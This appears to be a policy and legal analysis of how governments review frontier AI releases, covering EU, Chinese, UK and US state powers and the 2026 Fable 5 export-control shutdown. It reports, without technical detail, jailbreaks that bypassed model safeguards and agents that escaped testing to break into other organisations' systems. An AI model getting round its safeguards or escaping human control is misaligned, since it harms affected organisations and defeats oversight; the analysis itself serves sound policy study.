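Order 14409 counts the review period back from the developer's chosen release date, so a late handover shortens the review. Under US merger law, the waiting period starts only when the companies have filed the required information, so a late or incomplete filing delays the merger instead. The clock for an AI review could similarly start only once the reviewers had a near-final checkpoint, a version with reduced safeguards and the tools needed to run both. Officials could delay the start by repeatedly asking for more documents, so they would need a short deadline for accepting the submission.

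Models change during a review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some checkpoints did better in tests related to weapons, while others did better in cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore counted the best score from any checkpoint. A review might never end if the review period restarted with every new checkpoint, but if it never restarted, a developer could replace the model on the last day. A compromise would be to extend the review only for tests that the change could affect.

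Merger law offers a way to limit extensions to a review. If officials need more information, they can demand it during the first 30 days. The companies then usually have to wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and officials need a court order to extend the period further. This gives the companies a reason to answer quickly and prevents officials from repeatedly extending the review on their own. The review can still be long, because large companies may take months to collect the documents.

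If the review period ends without a decision, the FDA can let a drug trial begin without written approval, partly because early trials usually involve few people under medical supervision. It can also order a hold after the trial has started. A limited release of a closed AI model is similar in some ways, since the developer knows who the users are and can cut off their access. Letting a release proceed automatically is riskier for an open-weight model because nobody can recall it.

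Under the opposite rule, licensing, the developer must keep waiting after the review deadline passes. This protects the public if the reviewers need more time, but it also lets an understaffed agency block a release by doing nothing. A compromise could allow limited release while tests continue, or send the decision to a senior official with a short deadline.

If a developer may release a model when the review period ends, the reviewers' silence can look like approval. The reviewers could prevent this by stating, on the last day, which tests they had completed, how many attempts they had made and which questions were still open. A customer could then tell the difference between a model that failed a dangerous task 300 times and one that the reviewers had tested for only three days.

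## What legal power do reviewers have over a release?

The reviewer's legal powers determine whether a developer must act on the result of a review or can ignore it. The table lists eight powers, roughly from weakest to strongest. A reviewer that has one of them does not necessarily have the others. The European Union, for example, can require a developer to withdraw a model but cannot make it wait for permission to launch one.

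| Power | What it allows | Who has it over frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Access by consent | The reviewer tests a model that the developer chooses to share | UK AISI, CAISI, and the NSA under Order 14409 |
| Compelled information | Officials demand documents, or the law prescribes regular reports | The EU and China; California, New York (from January 2027) and Illinois, mainly through prescribed reports |
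| Publication of findings | The reviewer tells the public what it found | UK AISI and CAISI, within their agreements with developers |
| Duty to answer | The developer must respond formally to a finding | No regime as a general duty; the EU comes closest, through its requests for measures |
| Conditions | The developer must add safeguards or limit access | The EU and China |
| Delay | The developer must wait while the review continues | China |
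| Refusal | Officials can forbid the release | China |
| Recall | Officials can have the developer withdraw a released model | The EU, and China by suspending the service |

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, several powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began.

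Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting the records that developers must already keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk even when it doesn't suspect the developer of breaking a rule. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an API, the interface other software uses to reach a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or versions with reduced safeguards, so a developer could dispute whether it has to supply them.

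Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can hold talks with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out the measures it requests. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

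A rich developer could in theory pay the fine and keep selling the model. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make this more expensive over time, but it sets no amount for them.

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model has no such condition, although withdrawal is more drastic. Judges would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

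None of these powers creates a waiting period, so officials may have nothing to evaluate until customers are already using the model.

### How the Commission has used them

The European Commission called technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and said it might use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. It had held these dialogues for a year before August.

The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had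 not published detailed summaries of their training data. The first round therefore probably dealt more with copyright than with dangerous capabilities.

The first test of the safety rules came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the office wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

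On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies, and it had taken no further steps publicly.

The case may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the law, complained that this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected the claim and said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a developer's loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

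Another Commission official was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The rules would begin to apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* published the statement in Italian.

The wording of the exemption gives this argument only weak support. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that escapes by accident hardly fits that definition. The Commission would have a stronger case against OpenAI if GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was already on the EU market at the time, because developers must manage the risks of models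 they have released. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Both companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose incident duties also apply during development, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. If the exemption covers the attack, EU law has a large gap in the period when OpenAI's agents were most dangerous.

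Reviewers with a legal right of access may also wait a long time to test a model. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Mythos after the American government issued export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted the same thing could happen again.

### China's assessment and filing

China requires developers to complete a security assessment and a filing before they open certain AI services to the public. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, applies this requirement to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

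The developer, or a firm it hires, carries out the assessment. The developer submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials check the documents and may try out the service before passing the file to the national office. The process can take months.

This Chinese filing procedure works much like licensing, although its name, *bei'an*, usually means registration rather than permission. A company cannot lawfully open a covered service to the public without completing it, and officials can return a file until the developer has fixed the faults. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes lists of successful filings but not failed ones, so outsiders cannot work out how often it refuses.

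The tests come from a technical document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over most of its content in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge filings. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. These are the main tests of a model's output:

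| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Some of the questions that a model should answer are about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid every sensitive subject. The standard also requires staff to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

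A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That pass mark may be tolerable for offensive or politically unwelcome text, but it would be far too lenient for working instructions for a biological weapon. The 2024 document advised developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make such weapons, but set no test or pass mark for those abilities.

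The measures also exclude models that the developer does not offer to the public in China, including those it uses only internally. After launch, officials can inspect a service, require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service if it breaks the rules. China therefore has the strongest powers over a public release, but it uses them mainly to control content.

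### The United Kingdom's lack of a statutory power

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory right to see a model, question its developer or delay its release. The institute therefore had no legal power to make Anthropic provide Claude Mythos 5.1 when the company declined to do so.

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election but has not put that promise into law. The institute can publish its findings and brief ministers, and ministers can put pressure on a company, but neither can order it to delay a release.

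Other British regulators have firmer powers over some AI products. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine services covered by the Online Safety Act 2023 and ask a court to block access to them. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. Neither regulator's powers were designed for a model that is good at hacking, and both regulators usually act after a product is in use.

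### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that regulate frontier developers mainly through disclosure requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

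These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of any outside evaluators. The law does not require outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so.

Some of the duties apply whether or not the company releases anything. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition of such an incident, an agent's loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging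 Face might qualify only under another part, such as the one on models that deceive their developers.

SB 53 gives officials no power to approve or delay a model. However, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. If a company's framework promised to withhold any model above a certain level of risk, releasing such a model could break the law. But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken that promise if it publishes the change and a justification.

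*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law supports trust more than verification, because it gives officials no right to test a model themselves. The report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

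New York came closer to restricting releases. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the rest close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

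Illinois followed with SB 315. Ziosi describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as similar to SB 53, which inspired them. Laws of this type give officials evidence but leave the release decision to the company.

Two other California measures concern private checks on developers. An early version of SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been optional and would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits under state law. Neither proposal would let an official stop a release, although the risk of a lawsuit might make a developer hesitate to launch without a certificate.

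Developers may challenge even disclosure requirements as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. Facts about safety tests are less politically sensitive than those policies, so SB 53 has a better chance of surviving a similar challenge.

### Could Washington require approval?

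Federal agencies have only the authority that Congress gives them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. It argues that even the Supreme Court's Trump-aligned majority would not rush to approve one.

Existing laws are only partial substitutes for a general licensing power. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand reports, contains no general power to approve new products. Export controls govern what goes to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They can badly disrupt a release, as Anthropic found in June 2026, but they give officials no general power to license software for Americans.

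The major questions doctrine makes it harder to stretch an old law to cover AI releases, because courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to reject a claim that the Clean Air Act let regulators shift electricity generation away from coal. A rule on which AI models Americans may use would almost certainly count as a major question. In February 2026, the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency powers law did not authorise tariffs, which makes judges less likely to find an AI licensing power in a similar law.

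Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, and officials could argue that testing models for cyberweapons falls within those areas. But they would still have to find words in a statute that allow licensing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law. Mr Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate this obstacle.

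A clear statute would largely resolve the major questions problem, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech.

#### Is a model speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine that no person can read as an argument.

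One comparison is with *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about export licences for encryption software. A federal appeals court treated source code, which programmers read, as expression, but did not extend this to object code, which only computers use. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

A model's output has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection, because people use models to express themselves and the amendment also protects the interests of readers and listeners. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the output as the user's speech, without giving the model rights of its own. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal court in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech.

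Opponents of licensing can reply that the division into parts is artificial. A building's fire exits work without expressing anything, but a language model's function is to produce text. If the government blocks the release of the weights, it also blocks everything people would have written with them.

#### Prior restraint

If the First Amendment applies, a licensing rule is a prior restraint: it stops expression beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that a direct ban on publication is invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

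In 1979, a federal judge granted the US government a rare injunction barring the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher thought a ban on publishing AI research would be hard to defend because, when they wrote, nobody had demonstrated that an AI system could cause destruction comparable to a hydrogen bomb's.

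Licensing a model is easier to defend, because developers can release any model that meets the criteria. For this kind of restraint, courts look for clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The present American process would probably fail if Congress made it compulsory without changing anything else, because its threshold is secret and the order provides for no appeal. A law that let an agency block a release by missing its own deadline would also be hard to defend, so Congress could not safely copy the FDA's system for new drugs, in which the company must wait until the agency decides.

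Courts will also ask whether a rule targets the content of speech. If it does, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard called strict scrutiny. A content-neutral rule has to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial connection to an important interest. Testing whether a model writes instructions for a biological weapon may count as targeting content. Testing whether an agent breaks into a network is closer to regulating conduct, so a licence based on cyber tests might be easier to defend than one based on biological tests.

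Supporters of licensing can cite several court decisions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. That reasoning could cover a model that helps people make biological weapons, although Mark and Scher concede that some courts may find loss of control over AI too abstract. In 2025, the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Lower courts have allowed restrictions on software for simulating nuclear reactions and on computer files for making untraceable guns.

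Critics reasonably object that training a model to pass a safety test can change how it responds to other subjects, even if the test concerns only weapons. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and safety training can strengthen political biases. A compulsory test might therefore change a great deal of lawful text. Mark and Scher hope that a better understanding of models will reduce these effects, but that is little help to a court that has to decide now. An official who can withhold a licence may also be tempted to pressure a company over its model's political answers.

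A law that covered a few severe dangers, published its criteria, set short deadlines and gave developers quick access to a judge would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. Its chances would improve if the review measured what a model can do without dictating its answers on other subjects. Mark and Scher see slow administration as a bigger obstacle, because an agency that has to follow normal rulemaking procedures may struggle to keep its rules up to date.

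### Which powers make a finding binding?

If testers discovered a week before launch that a model could break into hospital networks unaided, UK AISI could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer could still release it. California's Attorney General might have a case if the launch violated the company's own framework, but probably not in time to prevent the launch. The European Commission could threaten a fine, but it would first have to establish that its powers cover a model not yet on the market. Chinese officials could hold back a public chatbot, but the tests in their standard would not have revealed the problem.

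A reviewer's finding can bind a developer before release only if the reviewer has a legal right to access the model without the developer's consent and the power to stop the launch while the danger remains. If access requires consent, a developer can avoid an unwelcome finding by refusing the test, and a reviewer who cannot stop the launch can only advise. The law could provide the power to stop a launch by requiring a licence for every model. A narrower law could allow releases by default and let officials issue a temporary order to stop a release when they find a specified danger.

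Reviewers also need the legal power to block a release if they want to enforce conditions on it. For example, officials may prefer to let only verified hospitals use a model. If the developer can lawfully launch without meeting that condition, compliance is voluntary.

The penalty also has to exceed what a developer gains by ignoring an order. A fine of 3% of turnover would hurt most companies, but a company that expected a new model to raise its profits by more than the fine might ignore the order and pay. That is harder to do when a court can enforce the order with growing penalties for contempt. A recall order can bind a developer after release, but it does little about weights that people have downloaded or secrets that an attacker has already stolen.

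Requiring companies to disclose information helps officials decide which models to test and whether a company's account is credible. Publication lets customers and investors react, but it may also alert attackers. Requiring a developer to answer a finding in writing would be a small burden and would not stop a launch. But the answer could become evidence in a later lawsuit, and a developer that had given its reasons for ignoring a warning could not claim it was never warned.

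## Has government review changed what was released?

American officials changed two major releases in the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models three days after launching them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the administration's request. Government testers have also found weaknesses that developers then fixed, but no finding by CAISI or UK AISI is known to have stopped a release in the cases below.

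| Case | Who found the problem | Power behind the response | What changed | Would it have changed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | None | Safeguards and security | Probably, once someone had found them |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon, after release | Export controls | Anthropic withdrew both models and added a filter | The filter perhaps, the withdrawal almost certainly not |
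| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Undisclosed | A request | General release moved to 9 July | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI, before release | None | No known change | Does not apply |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own decision | OpenAI cancelled the release | It changed without a known government request |

### Repairs by consent

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems. These included security flaws in an OpenAI agent that operates a computer for its user, and ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. Both companies said they had used the findings to strengthen their products.

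The testers could not order these repairs, but the companies had good reasons to make them. A security flaw puts customers at risk, and a developer can often fix one without delaying a launch. The companies would probably have fixed the same problems if a private researcher had reported them, so the governments' main contribution was finding them. Both accounts come from the developers, who chose what to publish, so they don't show how often developers received a finding and did nothing.

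Government review that depends on the developer's consent works less well when fixing a problem would delay a launch. In June 2026, UK AISI found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours, and Anthropic released the model while the institute was still testing it.

### What governments knew before Fable 5's release

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5, which lacks the filters on hacking, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), automated filters called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers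 to catch some harmless requests too, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

These filters mattered a great deal. In one test of attacks on the Firefox browser, the unfiltered model produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models.

UK AISI examined Mythos 5 and its safeguards before release. It received early checkpoints and judged the model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute also used a new range called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but adds antivirus software and other basic defences. No model finished it, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other.

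The institute then received the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about offensive hacking. That is much less than guiding the model through a whole attack, but Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also reported the finding in its system card, where it said it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

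It is less clear what American testers had seen. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to attack Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. It does not name the American agency or say how many of those hours the agency spent. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release and the government did not object. If both accounts are right, American officials knew the date and had tested the safeguards.

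Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that the launch of Fable 5 would be the first test case for Order 14409. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that Anthropic released the model without waiting for the order's clearinghouse, which could have signed off on the release. But the order assigns the clearinghouse to coordinate work on software flaws, not to approve models, and the framework for reviewing models was not due until August. Mr Trump had signed the order only a week before the launch. A full 30-day review ending on 9 June would have had to begin on 10 May, before the order existed.

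### The shutdown

The warning that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the White House then asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency agreed that users could bypass the safeguards.

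Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

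The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Mr Amodei declined to do either. Mr Sacks said the government acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details to work from.

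Accounts also differ on where Mr Amodei had been. An official said Anthropic had claimed he was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Neither account is independent, but they are compatible on the main point. Officials wanted Fable taken offline immediately. Anthropic thought the flaw was too minor to justify that and kept the model running until it received a legal order.

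### Was the evidence strong enough?

The Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials feared that the method gave the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted users of Mythos 5.

Anthropic argued in its defence that weaker models could do the same work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic considered the request a borderline case, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution even though it was routine work for defenders.

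Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

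This is fairly good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the method used to get past the filters, which might also have worked for harder tasks that no weaker model could do. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability, but Anthropic ran those tests and had a commercial interest in the result. The government has not published any evidence that the method worked for harder tasks.

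The government also has not explained how it assessed the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Less than a day passed between Amazon's first calls and the letter, which is enough time to reproduce a known jailbreak but probably too little to find out how far it extends.

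The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already removed that model's cyber safeguards for its trusted users, so they didn't need a jailbreak. A suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would better explain the order's scope. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that this suspicion was part of the White House's reasoning. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak with the company.

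UK AISI's finding had been public since launch day and concerned the same safeguards, yet the US administration took no known action on it. The administration acted only when Amazon and other large companies called senior officials directly. Amazon's result may have been more alarming, but the company also had easier access to officials who could act on it.

### The legal basis

Mr Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice in which the government tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter, dated 12 June, required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

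Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal provisions that the letter cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

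American law treats some transfers to a foreign national inside the United States as "deemed exports" to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic shut everyone out because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The effect was close to a worldwide recall, which the department had no general power to order.

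This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The main legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Members of Congress had also introduced the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. As Mayer Brown points out, this suggests they thought BIS lacked that power.

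Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train an imitation on a huge number of those answers, a technique called distillation. But engineers can also reverse-engineer a program's object code, which the regulations expressly exclude from deemed exports. The essay therefore concludes that the department's theory is a stretch.

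The letter's scope is another weak point. The regulation it cites concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and occupation. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a risk from hostile intelligence services. That evidence could justify keeping the models from those services, but hardly from all foreigners.

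Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little left to undo.

### How the controls ended

Talks between Anthropic and the government began at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Staff from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office took part, and Mr Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. CAISI's Chris Fall also held technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). CAISI could test the safeguards and advise, but the decision to lift the controls was Mr Lutnick's.

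On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 remained under the original controls until the department lifted them on 30 June, and it returned to customers the next day.

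The technical change was small. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, its view seems to conflict with Mr Kessler's account of the risk assessment. But this is Anthropic's summary of its regulator's opinion, and Anthropic does not say when the tests took place.

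Anthropic's promises may matter more than the filter. In a letter seen by Reuters, Mr Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Mr Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

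Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to:

- give designated government partners expanded early access to the models and their safeguards;
- assign technical staff to work with the government's testers;
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it built in response;
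- provide computing power for government testing and research.

Some of this continued work the company was already doing with CAISI. The rest gave American testers more than they had before, and the threat of new controls made the promises harder to break than an ordinary voluntary agreement. Britain could make no such threat when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September.

Without the order, Anthropic would almost certainly have kept Fable online, since it had spent Friday resisting requests to withdraw it. It might well have added the filter anyway, because it regularly updates its classifiers and accepted that Amazon had found a real, if minor, gap. Officials can argue that they had asked for a fix from the start and got one only by issuing the order. But fixing a single filter did not obviously require a shutdown of almost three weeks, and the security teams that relied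 on Mythos 5 lost a useful defensive tool for two of those weeks.

### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mr Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. The company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

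OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. It is not known to have received an export-control letter, and the framework under Order 14409 did not yet exist. But OpenAI had just seen the government take its main competitor's best model off the market, so it had reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. The Center for American Progress argues that Anthropic's treatment served as a threat to other developers. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI gave a different explanation, calling the limited launch a "short-term step" and the best route to wider access.

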